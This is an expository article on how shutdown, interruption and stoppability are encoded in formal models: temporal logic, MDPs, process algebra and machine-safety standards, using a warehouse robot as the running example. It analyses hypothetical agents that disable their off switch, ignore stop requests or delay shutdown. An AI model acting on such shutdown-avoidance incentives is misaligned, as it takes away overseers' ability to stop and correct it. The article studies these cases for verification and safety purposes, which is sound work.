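# How shutdown and interruption are modelled in formal descriptions of agents

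## States, transitions and three tests of whether an agent can be stopped

A formal model of an agent describes mathematically the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, and what may follow from each action. Computer scientists working on verification use such models to look for faults in hardware and software. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour from numerical rewards, use them to work out what an agent will do. Neither kind of model includes shutdown by default, so whoever writes the model has to add it. They can represent it as a state, an action, an instruction, an outside override, or the point at which the description ends.

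*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) treats the ability to turn a system off as one of the primary tools against a misbehaving AI. It analyses a game in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable the switch. The paper shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except where the human is perfectly rational. Work of this kind is about what an agent has reason to do, as is much of the discussion of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues' 2015 term for an agent's readiness to tolerate or assist its programmers' corrections. Whether an agent can be stopped depends first on which transitions the model allows. If no transition leads from a given state to off, the agent cannot be turned off from that state, whatever its motives.

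### Transition systems and two phrases of temporal logic

A transition system consists of a set of states, a starting state, and labelled moves from state to state, called transitions. For example, a lamp with a push button has two states, Lit and Dark. It starts in Dark, and a transition labelled *push* runs in each direction. A path is a sequence of states in which a transition leads from each state to the next, and a state is reachable if some path leads to it from the starting state.

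Valmari (2015), in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, calls a state terminal if no transition leads out of it. In an absorbing state, every available move is a self-transition, meaning a move from the state back to itself, so the system never leaves. Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh distinguishes an absorbing state from a final state, in which the agent has no actions because the episode ends when it arrives.

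To state requirements on such a system, verification researchers use temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a handful of operators for what happens over time. In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an efficient procedure for checking a finite system against formulas of computation tree logic (CTL). The tree is the tree of possible futures, which branches wherever a state has more than one successor. Two phrases of this logic are enough for most of what follows:

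- AG f, "always f", is true at a state if f holds at every state on every path from there. For two programs that share a printer, AG ¬(both printing) is the requirement that they never print at once.
- EF f, "possibly at some point f", is true at a state if some path from there leads to a state where f holds. At Dark, EF Lit is true, because one push is enough.

The phrases can be nested, so AG EF f is true if, from every state the system can get into, some path leads to f. Watt's example in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking* is AG (EF Restart), which means that from any state it is possible to get to one where Restart holds. The same pattern has several names. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, describes it as always being able to return to the starting state, and Valmari relates it to the "home properties" of Petri nets, another formalism for concurrent systems. *QCTL model-checking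 with QBF solvers* (2020) uses the name "reset property" for a version that holds if there is a set of at most m states such that the system can always get to one of them. The paper tests this on a system whose starting state leads into n separate loops, where the property holds only if m is at least n. Applied to shutdown, this means that a machine that can lock itself into n different loops needs each loop to contain an off state or have an exit to one.

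EF is weak, which mostly suits it to shutdown. The stronger AF f requires that f come about on *every* path, but people who install an off switch want to be able to stop the machine, not to guarantee that it stops. AF off also fails in almost any model with an operator, since there is always a path on which the operator never presses anything. Clarke and colleagues handle such paths with a fairness condition, which limits the analysis to paths along which each of a chosen list of conditions holds infinitely often. Valmari thinks EF makes fairness assumptions unnecessary, though he allows that it may not be strict enough for every practical purpose.

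Whether a stop was still possible at a given moment also depends on how the possible runs branch from that moment, and this can differ between two machines with identical logs. Farzan's lecture slides illustrate branching with a textbook example of two drinks machines. One takes a coin and then unpredictably delivers soda or beer. The other has a button for each drink and, once the coin is in, blocks one of the buttons at random. An observer who records only payments and drinks gets the same set of records from both machines, so no formula of linear temporal logic, which describes runs one at a time, can distinguish them. AG EF off also depends on branching and has no equivalent in linear temporal logic.

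To check EF off, an algorithm starts with the set containing only the off state, adds every state that has a transition into the set, and repeats until it finds no new states. The final set contains the states from which off is possible. AG EF off then holds if every reachable state is in that set. Clarke and colleagues show that checking any CTL formula takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of states and transitions. Their 1986 program handled several hundred states in seconds.

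The method is now used on agents built from language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) takes a plan that a language model has written as a Python program and turns it into a finite system. The system's states are points in the program, labelled with security-relevant facts. A model checker then examines the system and returns an offending path if a CTL property fails. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in this area. It adds that standard temporal logic is limited because it gives only yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model's behaviour is probabilistic.

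### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, probabilities and rewards to a transition system. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, rewards R and a discount factor γ. In state s the agent picks an action a, P(s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and the agent receives a reward that may depend on s, a and the next state. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, which the agent uses to pick its action.

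The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a single reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be included in the state. Gunter and colleagues cover agents that learn by counting the agent's memory as part of the state, which turns a changing policy into a fixed function of a larger state.

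CTL can be applied to an MDP by ignoring the probabilities and treating the MDP as a graph, with a transition from one state to another wherever some action has a nonzero chance of leading there. This graph contains every move the agent *could* make. Fixing a policy leaves only the moves the agent *would* make, which can change whether AG EF off holds. The agent can pass when the full graph fails, because its policy never enters a state from which off is unreachable. It can also fail when the full graph passes, because the only path to off requires an action that the policy never selects. Gunter and colleagues apply their test to the policy, so the agent may have actions that would evade shutdown as long as it does not select them.

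### Three tests

"The agent can be stopped" runs together at least three requirements.

The formula AG EF off expresses reachability of off. It holds if, from every state the system can get into, some path leads to an off state.

Non-refusal requires that no action of the agent can block, undo or prevent the stop signal. This signal is the event, normally caused by a person, that is meant to bring the agent to the off state. A model fails the test if, in some state, the signal gets through under one of the agent's actions but another action would keep it from getting through, now or later. Plain CTL is awkward here because A and E range over all moves without separating the agent's from the operator's. Alternating-time temporal logic, which extends CTL to several players, can express that the operator has a way to turn the agent off whatever the agent does.

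Permanence means that once the system is off, it stays off unless someone outside restarts it. If we remove those restarts from the model, we can write permanence as AG (off → AG off).

None of the three follows from the other two, and very small systems are enough to show it.

Suppose a machine has three states, On, Severed and Off, and its only action is to work. In On, the operator can press a switch that moves the machine to Off, which is absorbing. At each step in On there is also a small chance that the cable to the switch breaks, which moves the machine to Severed, and no transition leads out of Severed. Reachability therefore fails in Severed, even though Off is permanent and the machine has not refused to stop, since it has only one action and the cable broke by chance. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for a related case. Its model separates the agent's decision to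 obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an agent that obeys and still cannot stop, for instance because it earlier created other agents that do not obey.

If a request replaces the cable, the operator's signal leads from On to a state Asked, where the agent has two actions: *comply*, which leads to Off, and *ignore*, which leads back to On. Every state has a path to Off, and Off is again absorbing, so reachability and permanence both hold. Non-refusal fails because the agent can ignore every request. EF is therefore a weak condition, since the path through *comply* satisfies it whether or not any agent would take that path. Some published definitions also allow refusal. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and they acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist for a while, provided it shuts down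 later.

For permanence, let a press in On lead to Off no matter what the agent is doing, and let a timer in the machine's firmware return it to On one step later. Off is reachable from everywhere and the agent has no way to block the press, yet the machine is running again almost at once. (If setting the timer were one of the agent's own actions, the agent would be undoing the stop, and non-refusal would fail too.)

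### A warehouse robot

A slightly richer example for comparing encodings is a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse. An operator has a switch that turns it off. The robot starts in the Working state. It can also be in Disabled, where it runs with its switch disconnected, or in Off. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | work | 1 | the operator presses the switch with probability 0.1, which leads to Off; otherwise Working |
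| Working | disable | 0 | Disabled, with certainty |
| Working | press the switch itself | 0 | Off |
| Disabled | work | 1 | Disabled; a press has no effect |

The table does not specify which transitions, if any, lead out of Off, or what reward the robot receives there. A reward-maximising robot's incentive to choose *disable* depends on that reward.

The three choices in Working closely resemble those in a philosophical decision problem due to Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may Leave a shutdown button alone, Prevent it from being pressed, or Press it. The button is pressed with probability g under Leave, a lower probability f under Prevent, and a higher probability h under Press. The warehouse robot is the case where g = 0.1, f = 0 and h = 1. *Disable* also has a precedent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small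 test environments for reinforcement learning. In its off-switch environment, an agent must cross a particular cell to reach its goal. The cell interrupts the agent with probability 50% unless the agent has first taken a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

Suppose the robot does nothing but work. The chance that it is still running after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is about half a percent at n = 50, and in the long run it reaches Off with probability 1. AF off is still false at Working, because there is a possible path on which the operator never presses. EF off is true there because a single transition leads from Working to Off.

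A backward search checks AG EF off, starting with the set {Off}. It adds Working, because a press by either the operator or the robot leads from Working to Off. It leaves out Disabled, whose only transition leads back to Disabled, and ends with {Off, Working}. But Disabled is reachable from Working in one step, through *disable*. The model therefore fails the reachability test, and a model checker would print the path from Working to Disabled as the counterexample.

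A hardware cut-off, such as a breaker that the robot cannot touch, fixes this by letting the operator cut the robot's power in Disabled. It adds a transition from Disabled to Off, so the backward search now collects all three states and AG EF off holds. Whether the model passes non-refusal depends on what counts as the stop signal. If the signal is a press of the switch, the model still fails, because the robot can disconnect the switch. If the signal is whichever of the two controls is currently live, the robot can delay a stop by one step with *disable* but cannot block it.

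The two verdicts on non-refusal differ only because the modeller counted different things as the signal. Such decisions can also hide a fault completely. Suppose the modeller of the robot without the cut-off merges Working and Disabled into a single state, Running, because the robot moves boxes in both. Running has a transition to Off, so AG EF off is now true, even though the robot with its switch disconnected is as hard to stop as before. A similar problem with states led to a revision of the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the original, an interrupted agent has to stay in the interruption cell until the episode ends, while an agent that escapes interruption walks on from the same cell. If the state is just the agent's position, that cell has an exit and cannot serve as a permanent off state. Whether the agent is stuck there depends on its history, which an MDP with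 those states cannot represent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) therefore adds one open cell below the interruption cell. The first interruption moves the agent into the new cell, where every later step interrupts it again, so the agent never leaves and permanence holds.

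## Off as a state with no exits

The simplest way to write shutdown into a transition system is to make Off a terminal state. For the warehouse robot this takes no extra work: a press leads from Working to Off, and the table of moves has no row for Off. Permanence holds automatically, because a run that reaches Off has no next state in which the robot could be on again. (Many model checkers accept only infinite paths, so their users give the terminal state a self-loop instead.)

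A terminal state is a state with no outgoing transitions, and a system can reach one for reasons other than shutdown. *Linear-Time Properties*, a chapter of the textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, notes that a sequential program that does not loop forever has a terminal state, where it ends. When several components run in parallel, a terminal state can also be a deadlock, in which each component waits for another. Suppose a robot enters a state called Jammed when its gripper waits for a signal from its arm while the arm waits for a signal from the gripper. Neither Jammed nor Off has an outgoing transition, so a verifier that checks only transitions cannot distinguish them. A robot with no off switch would pass the test "from every state, some path leads to a terminal state" if it could reach Jammed from every state.

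### Finished and stuck in process algebra

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), Tony Hoare's notation for systems whose components interact through shared events, has a separate process for each case. *Translating between models of concurrency* (2019) describes STOP as a process that does nothing and represents deadlock, and SKIP as one that terminates successfully. The notation a → P stands for a process that offers the event a and then behaves as P. *Implicit Recursive Characteristics of STOP* (2019) repeats Hoare's example of a vending machine that serves one customer:

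VMONE = coin → (choc → SKIP | toffee → SKIP)

The machine VMONE takes a coin, delivers a chocolate or a toffee, and terminates with SKIP. If we replace SKIP with STOP, the customer notices no difference, since the machine delivers the same sweets and then does nothing. But SKIP performs a special last event, written ✓ and pronounced "success", which STOP never performs. Other parts of the system can depend on this event. In CSP, P ; Q runs Q once P has terminated successfully, so in VMONE ; REFILL the refill begins if the machine ends in SKIP but not if it ends in STOP.

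*Angelic Processes* (2015) distinguishes SKIP from STOP by one Boolean variable, wait′. Both processes leave the trace, the list of events so far, unchanged, but wait′ is false for SKIP, which has ended, and true for STOP, which waits forever for its environment.

A combination of processes can behave as STOP even if none of them contains STOP. Suppose P = a → b → SKIP and Q = b → a → SKIP, and each event can occur only if P and Q perform it together. P must begin with a and Q with b, so nothing ever happens, although each process would finish if run alone. Finding such cases requires searching the combined system. The FDR tool does this by expanding the entire model and checking it exhaustively. *A framework for verifying deadlock and nondeterminism in UML activity diagrams* (2019) applies FDR to flowchart-like design diagrams.

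In CSP, we can model a robot that has shut down as SKIP and a jammed one as STOP, and a maintenance routine can start when the termination event ✓ occurs. This suits a robot that runs its own shutdown routine better than one that loses power, because the process itself has to perform ✓ and a robot without power can't perform any event.

### A stop action in Peterson's algorithm

Valmari puts terminal states into models for a different purpose. In *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, a 2015 conference paper with a 2017 journal version, he lets each process stop for good and then checks whether the others can carry on. His example is mutual exclusion, where several processes, which he calls customers, share something that only one may use at a time. The part of the program in which a customer uses it is that customer's critical section. An algorithm for this problem must never let two customers into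 their critical sections at the same time, and must eventually let in every customer that tries.

Peterson's algorithm for n customers puts n − 1 gates in front of the critical section. At gate j, customer i takes three steps:

1. It writes j into the shared variable Q[i], which records the gate it is at.
2. It writes its own number i into the shared variable TURN[j], which gives the other customers priority.
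3. It waits until every other customer's Q is less than j, or until TURN[j] holds some other customer's number.

When customer i leaves the critical section, it sets Q[i] back to 0. With two customers there is a single gate.

Valmari modelled this in C++ for his own model checker, ASSET. Each customer's local state goes from 0 (idle) through 1–6 (trying) to 7 (in the critical section), then back to 0. He used ASSET to check that two customers are never in state 7 together, and that from every reachable state some path leads to one where customer 0 is in state 7. He could not require every path to lead there, because each step of the algorithm may read only one shared variable. The wait at the gate is therefore a loop of several steps, and some path repeats it forever. For two customers, ASSET found 133 states and reported no error.

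In a second model, Valmari let each customer in state 0 either start trying or move to a new state 8, which has no exits. The other customers cannot influence this choice. He counted state 8 as acceptable alongside state 7, since a customer that has stopped does not need to enter its critical section. This time the state space had 163 states and 326 transitions, and ASSET reported an error. In the counterexample, customer 1 stops, and customer 0 then starts trying, writes its two shared variables and goes round the waiting loop. Once customer 0 has started trying, no path leads to its critical section.

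The cause is a numbering mistake. Peterson counts gates from 1 and uses Q[i] = 0 to mean that customer i is not trying. The model numbers them from 0, as C++ arrays do, so Q[1] = 0 could mean either that customer 1 is not trying or that it is at the first gate. Customer 0, at gate 0, waits for Q[1] to fall below 0, which never happens. Otherwise it can pass only if TURN changes, and that happens only if customer 1 comes to the gate and writes its own number in TURN.

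In the first model, an idle customer's only action was to start trying. Whenever customer 0 was waiting, customer 1 would therefore eventually reach the gate, overwrite TURN and let customer 0 through. One half of the waiting condition was broken, but this made no difference because the other half was certain to come true. A real program may use a shared printer once and never again, but no customer did that in any run of the first model.

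Valmari corrected the fault by storing j + 1 in Q instead of j and adjusting the comparison. The corrected model has 574 states for two customers, and ASSET found no error in it, whichever customer he tested.

It may seem arbitrary to allow a stop in state 0 and nowhere else. The customary alternative is an assumption of weak fairness, under which an action that stays possible must eventually happen. The modeller makes this assumption for every action except requests, so a customer may stay idle forever but may not stay in the critical section forever. Valmari defends the explicit stop by looking for the worst customer that a correct algorithm still has to cope with. Using ⊓ for a choice that a process makes by itself, we can write his generic customer in CSP as

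CUSTOMER = STOP ⊓ (request → enter → leave → CUSTOMER)

This customer may stop before any request, but once it has made one it enters and leaves as it should. Several theories of process algebra define when one process is at least as good as another, so that replacing a component with a better one never makes the whole system worse. *Fair Testing* (Rensink and Vogler, 2005) develops one of them. By such a standard, every acceptable customer is at least as good as CUSTOMER, so an algorithm that works with CUSTOMER works with all of them. The stopped customer is STOP rather than SKIP because it performs no ✓, so the modeller has to decide whether it has finished or is stuck when checking the terminal states.

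Valmari and Hansen (2018), in *Progress Checking for Dummies*, make the same case to newcomers. They slightly change a well-known model so that it is badly wrong but still passes a progress check, then catch the error by adding a "termination branch". They also describe a problem that can hide progress errors even when the modeller assumes weak fairness.

### Checking only the terminal states

A model is AG EF terminating ("always may-terminating" in the published conference version) if every reachable state has a path to a terminal state. Valmari proves that in such models a verifier can find every lack of possible progress by looking only at terminal states.

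A progress state is one in which the user has no unanswered request, because they have either asked for nothing or received what they asked for. The theorem is that an AG EF terminating model has a reachable state from which no progress state can be reached if and only if it has a reachable terminal state that is not a progress state.

To prove this, suppose that no path leads from some reachable state s to a progress state. Since the model is AG EF terminating, some path leads from s to a terminal state t, and t cannot be a progress state because s has no path to one. Conversely, a terminal state that is not a progress state has no path to any other state, so progress is impossible from it. The modeller therefore only has to write a test for terminal states, and this test can cover all the customers at once.

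The theorem needs its premise, as the faulty Peterson model shows. A customer in that model has a move in every local state except 8, so the system is terminal only when both customers have stopped, and then neither has a request open. Inspecting only the terminal states would reveal nothing wrong. The fault shows up as a failure of the premise, because no path leads from customer 0's endless wait to a terminal state. ASSET therefore treats a failure of AG EF termination as an error in its own right, and looks for one with the same kind of backward search it uses for AG EF off, starting from the terminal states.

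A mistake Valmari made by accident is better evidence for the check than the Peterson example, which he built to make a point. *A State Space Tool for Models Expressed In C++* (Valmari, 2015) models a ring of servers, each with one customer. A single token travels round the ring, and only the server holding it may admit its customer to the critical section. Requests for the token travel in the opposite direction. Idle customers may stop for good, and ASSET accepts a terminal state only if every customer has stopped, so it is an error if everything is stuck while a customer is still waiting.

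In an early version, Valmari left out a condition, so a server would pass on its neighbour's request for the token even when the neighbour already held it. Mutual exclusion still held and every customer could still get in, so the ordinary checks did not reveal the error. ASSET checks AG EF termination only when a method for shrinking the state space is switched on. When Valmari switched it on, ASSET found a run in which both customers had stopped but the servers kept passing the token round forever in response to a leftover request, so the system never shut down.

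### Smaller state spaces

The method for shrinking the state space is the reason for the word "stubborn" in Valmari's title. The number of states grows steeply with the number of processes, from 574 for two customers in the corrected Peterson model to more than 26 million for four. A stubborn set is a selection of transitions made separately for each state, and the model checker explores only the possible transitions in that selection. The selection has to meet three conditions:

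- Unless the state is terminal, at least one selected transition is possible there.
- If a selected transition can happen after a sequence of unselected ones, it can also happen before them, and the system ends up in the same state.
- Unselected transitions cannot make a selected transition impossible if it is possible now.

Valmari had already shown in *Stubborn Sets for Reduced State Space Generation* that the basic method keeps all terminal states. Any path to a terminal state must include at least one of the transitions selected at its start, since otherwise some selected transition would still be possible at the end, and the final state would not be terminal. By the second condition, the first selected transition on the path can move to the front. The model checker explores it, and the same argument applies to the rest of the path, which is one step shorter. The reduced exploration therefore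 reaches the same terminal state through the same transitions, possibly in a different order.

The weakness of the basic method is known as the ignoring problem. If a clock ticks forever next to a faulty controller, with no connection between them, a selection that contains only the tick meets all three conditions in every state. The exploration could then consist only of clock ticks and never reach the fault. The usual remedies add conditions, which make the selections larger and reduce the savings.

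AG EF termination makes these extra conditions unnecessary for safety errors. If a forbidden transition can occur, some path containing it leads to a terminal state, and the reduced exploration contains a reordering of that path, including the forbidden transition. In the example, the modeller would have to give the clock a way to stop as well. Valmari also proves that the reduced state space is AG EF terminating exactly when the full one is, so a tool can check for AG EF termination without building the full state space.

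The table gives the number of states that ASSET found in Valmari's experiments with Peterson's algorithm, first in full and then with stubborn sets.

| Model | 2 customers | 3 customers | 4 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, without a stop | 133 / 88 | 38,038 / 18,817 | 12,346,971 / 4,312,993 |
| Faulty, with a stop | 163 / 116 | 43,675 / 23,134 | 14,186,506 / 5,316,461 |
| Corrected, with a stop | 574 / 378 | 96,854 / 44,868 | 26,209,918 / 9,318,636 |

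Adding the stop enlarges the full state space by 23% for two customers and by about 15% for three and four. For the corrected model with four customers, stubborn sets cut the running time from 184 seconds to 63 on a dual-core laptop. The savings were much larger in the token ring. With ten customers, Valmari counted 81,933,120 states in the full state space and 1,514,900 with stubborn sets. Treating rotations of the ring as a single state reduced the count to 151,490, and the time fell from 262 seconds to 0.9. How much stubborn sets save evidently depends on how loosely the components are connected.

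### Orderly stops and halts in mid-operation

Valmari's construction, read as a model of shutdown, has no operator. A customer moves to state 8 by its own choice, and no other process can cause or prevent the move. A customer could keep making requests forever, and the model would still be AG EF terminating. The model also has no stop signal, so it cannot be used to test whether a customer would refuse one.

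The whole system is in a terminal state only when every customer has stopped. If customer 1 has stopped but customer 0 is still running, the system can still move, so checking for a terminal state does not reveal that customer 1 is off. To check whether one component is off, the modeller has to label its off state, for instance as "customer 1 is in state 8", and test for that label.

The model also lets customers stop only when they are idle. A customer that is waiting or in the critical section has to finish first, whereas an off switch on a real machine usually works whatever the machine is doing. Suppose we let customers halt at any point in the corrected two-customer model, and customer 0 halts inside its critical section. Q[0] stays at 1, because customer 0 never reaches the line that resets it. Customer 1 then comes to the gate, writes its own number into TURN, and waits for Q[0] to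 return to 0 or for TURN to change. Only customer 0 could make either change, so customer 1 waits forever. The same happens if customer 0 halts at the gate after writing its two variables.

ASSET would report an error here even though the algorithm is correct. Valmari points out that if a customer never leaves the critical section, no algorithm can let the others in without violating mutual exclusion. He therefore requires customers to leave once they have entered, and excludes halts mid-operation from the model.

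We could instead let every customer halt in every state, so that customer 1 could at least halt while it waits. Every state would then have a path to a terminal state, and AG EF termination would hold trivially. But the check for progress would become useless. If a halted customer counts as satisfied, as a customer in state 8 does, every customer can always reach a satisfactory state by halting, and we would again miss the original numbering mistake. If a customer that halts in the middle of a request counts as unsatisfied, every model has a terminal state with an open request, whether or not the algorithm is correct. The check is informative only because Valmari lets customers halt in so few states, whereas an operator who wants to be able to turn the machine off at any moment needs halting to be possible in every state.

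The same conflict arises in the warehouse if two robots share an aisle that is wide enough for only one. The Working state covers both a robot at its dock and a robot halfway down the aisle with a box, and a press takes either one to the same Off state. If we split Off into Off-at-dock and Off-in-aisle, neither state has an exit, so permanence holds for both, but a robot in Off-in-aisle permanently blocks the other robot's way through.

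An orderly switch would let the robot leave the aisle before it turns off. Shutdown would then depend on the robot completing the drive, and if the robot could keep working instead, the model would fail non-refusal. A switch that cuts the power at once doesn't let the robot keep working, but someone then has to clear the aisle. To include this step, the model needs a transition from Off-in-aisle to Off-at-dock for a person towing the robot away. Off-in-aisle is then no longer a terminal state, even though the robot is off.

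## Shutdown as a self-transition: idling, pausing and staying off

Many formalisms don't allow terminal states, and a model in which a person can turn the robot back on also needs a transition out of Off. Modellers therefore often write shutdown as a self-transition, which leads from a state back to itself. This loop can represent a robot that misses one step, if the robot can take other actions in that state, or one that never works again, if it can't.

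### Pausing for one step and staying off

Suppose the warehouse model has no Off state, and a press leads from Working back to Working, with the robot standing still for that step. At the next step the robot can again choose *work*, *disable* or *press the switch itself*, so the press only pauses it. With a 10% chance of a press at each step, a robot that always chooses *work* loses 5 steps out of 50 on average. The operator has to press ten times in a row to keep it still for ten steps. If the robot chooses *disable*, further presses have no effect.

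Shutdown is not permanent in this model because a press leaves the state unchanged, so later behaviour cannot depend on whether the operator has just pressed. If we label Working as off to test this, AG (off → AG off) is false, because *disable* leads from Working to Disabled, where the robot is running.

Now put Off back into the model and give it the robot's three actions, each of which leads back to Off. On average the robot gets through about 9 steps before the first press, and after that it never works again. In the notation of MDPs, a pause in state s needs only one action a for which P(s, a) gives s probability 1. An absorbing state needs this for every action. (The reward on these loops affects what the robot prefers, but not whether Off is permanent.)

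Editing the model can therefore make shutdown no longer permanent. Suppose a fourth action, *install update*, is added that reboots the robot from Off into Working. The three old actions still lead from Off back to Off, but Off is no longer absorbing. Confirming that Off is permanent requires checking every action available there, not only the one called *shut down*.

### Adding a latch

A latch, which adds one bit to the state, turns the pause into a lasting stop. A press sets the latch, the robot's actions have no effect while it is set, and only the operator can clear it. The robot can be in three states: Working with the latch clear, Working with the latch set, and Disabled with the latch clear. Disabled with the latch set never occurs, because a press has no effect in Disabled.

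We define "off" to mean that the latch is set, and we remove the operator's reset from the model, as the permanence test requires. Every action in Working with the latch set is then a self-transition, and AG (off → AG off) holds. If we leave the reset in, the formula fails, as it should for a machine that someone can turn back on.

The latch would not pass if the robot could clear the bit, for instance if the bit were a variable in the robot's own memory. The latch also doesn't improve reachability, because no path leads out of Disabled.

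### Why formalisms require a move in every state

*Reactive Temporal Logic* (2020) reports that almost all work on temporal logic counts a path as complete only if it is infinite. If Off is a terminal state, no infinite path passes through it, so under this convention EF off is false at Working even though the switch works.

The standard way to handle deadlocked states, as *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) describes it, is to add a silent transition from each one to itself. This turns the transition system into a Kripke structure, in which every state has a successor and is labelled with the facts true in it. The alternative is to leave deadlocked states without successors and count a path as complete if it is infinite or ends in one of them.

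Models with several players need loops for a different reason. Alternating-time temporal logic uses concurrent game structures, in which every player picks a move at each step and the combination determines the next state. If one player had no move, there would be no combination and the game would end for everyone, so the definition requires every player to have at least one move in every state. A robot that is off therefore needs an idle move, such as *wait*. The operator can wait or reset, and the system stays in Off as long as both wait.

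In this logic, permanence can be defined without removing restarts from the model, namely as the condition that whenever the robot is off, the operator has a strategy that keeps it off forever. The latched robot satisfies this condition because the operator can simply not reset it. But the condition is too weak to distinguish a latch from a pause. A robot that has no *disable* action and pauses for one step after each press also satisfies it, because the operator can keep pressing.

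In linear temporal logic, as Valmari explains, every model has an imaginary "idling" transition that is always possible, even while the system is busy. An idle step in Working is a pause. Under the customary assumption of weak fairness, representing a robot that stays off requires a separate state. Weak fairness excludes a run that idles in Working forever, because *work* stays possible throughout and so must eventually happen. It allows a run to remain forever in an off state where the robot can only wait.

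### What a self-loop hides

Once Off has a self-loop, a search for terminal states no longer finds it. If the modeller has added a self-loop to every terminal state, the search also misses the deadlock in Jammed. Valmari's check for AG EF termination reports an error in every such model, because no terminal states are left. Suppose the model also has a state Stuck, in which the robot keeps trying to compute a route around a blocked aisle and never finds one. Its only transition is a self-loop, so without labels a verifier cannot distinguish Stuck from Off or Jammed.

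van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2009), in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection*, call a state with no outgoing transition a deadlock and one whose only outgoing transition is a self-loop a livelock. They use temporal logic without the operator for "in the next state", which suits descriptions that ignore how many internal steps a system takes. They note that counting paths that end in a terminal state as complete has the same effect on formulas as adding a self-loop to every deadlock. Allowing terminal states in a model is therefore not enough to let a formula detect them.

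The difference matters when a stopped component runs alongside others. A deadlocked process 0 and a process Δ0 that takes silent steps forever satisfy the same formulas on their own. But suppose each runs in parallel with a process that can perform a single action a. With 0, a happens on every path because it is the only possible move. With Δ0, the silent steps can continue forever, so on some path a never happens.

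In the warehouse, *a* could be a conveyor delivering a box while the robot is off. If Off is terminal, the box arrives on every path. If the modeller adds a loop to Off before combining the robot with the conveyor, AF delivered fails, because on one path the robot's loop repeats forever and the conveyor never moves. The model then implies that a switched-off robot can hold up an unconnected conveyor. The modeller can avoid this by combining the components before adding loops, or by assuming weak fairness for the conveyor.

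Some process equivalences do distinguish 0 from Δ0. Roughly, two states are branching bisimilar if each can match the other's visible actions, possibly after silent steps that do not change what it can do. Branching bisimulation with explicit divergence also requires that if one state can take silent steps forever while remaining equivalent to where it started, the other can too. Only Δ0 can do this. Van Glabbeek and colleagues prove that this equivalence makes the fewest distinctions of any that refines the original one and remains valid when processes run in parallel.

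They also give two equally expressive ways to make temporal logic agree with this equivalence. One adds a quantifier that ranges only over infinite paths, so that "there is an infinite path from here" is true at Stuck and false at a terminal Off. The other adds one new state, labelled δ, with a transition to itself and a transition to it from every deadlock. Off then leads to δ and Stuck does not. But Jammed also leads to δ, so a model of shutdown still needs a separate label for off.

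*Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020), which covers properties that compare several runs of a system, uses a simpler method. It adds a self-loop to each terminal state and labels that state *halt*. Van Glabbeek and colleagues reject such labels as too expressive for their purpose, because a formula could then distinguish a system that has stopped from one that will stop after some silent steps. An engineer may want to treat the two systems as interchangeable, but a technician who is about to reach into the robot needs to know whether it has already stopped.

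### Latching and reset in machine-safety standards

Emergency stops on industrial machines have used latches for decades. ISO's standard for them, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it by releasing the button or other device. Until then, no start command may affect the operations it stopped. The reset itself must not start the machine.

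To represent these rules we need two stopped states, one before the reset and one after it. In the table, "no effect" means a self-transition.

| State | Press | Reset | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Latched | no effect | no effect |
| Latched | no effect | Ready | no effect |
| Ready | Latched | no effect | Working |

If the reset leads straight to Working, a model could still pass the permanence test, since a person has restarted the machine, but it would violate the standard. Latched is also not a terminal state for the whole machine, because the stop must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

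A figure in the ISO (1996) edition places a reset between the stop and the restart. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) then made manual reset and mechanical latching compulsory. With a mechanical latch, the extra bit is the position of a button, which the control program cannot change unless someone gives it a way to move the button. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), now in its second edition, is a separate standard for such devices.

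Under IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, a person can reset an emergency stop only by hand at the device that triggered it. If people have pressed several buttons, the machine cannot restart until they have reset them all. With three buttons, the latches have eight possible combinations, and only one allows a start.

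A colleague can still release the button too early. IDEC's *Intended resetting*, a guide from a maker of emergency stop switches, points out that ISO 13850 requires resets to be intentional but does not require protection against unintended ones. The standard does require the machine's instructions to include looking for the reason for the stop before releasing the device. When several people are working inside a danger zone, IDEC suggests that each put a padlock on the pressed switch and keep the key. In a model, each padlock is another bit that only one person can clear.

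The warehouse robot's *disable* action would violate ISO 13850, under which the emergency stop must be available at all times. Some real controls can still lose their connection. The 2006 edition covers portable control units that people can unplug, and includes a warning against confusing active controls with inactive ones. For wireless controls, the IEC requires continuous or regular checks that the control still works. If the control fails for longer than a set time, the machine must stop automatically and must not restart merely because the connection returns.

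In the warehouse model, this rule adds a transition from Disabled to Off. AG EF off then holds, and the robot can use *disable* to delay shutdown only for as long as the monitor allows. The robot must have no way to turn off the monitor, or the model would need another state like Disabled.

### Standing still with the power on

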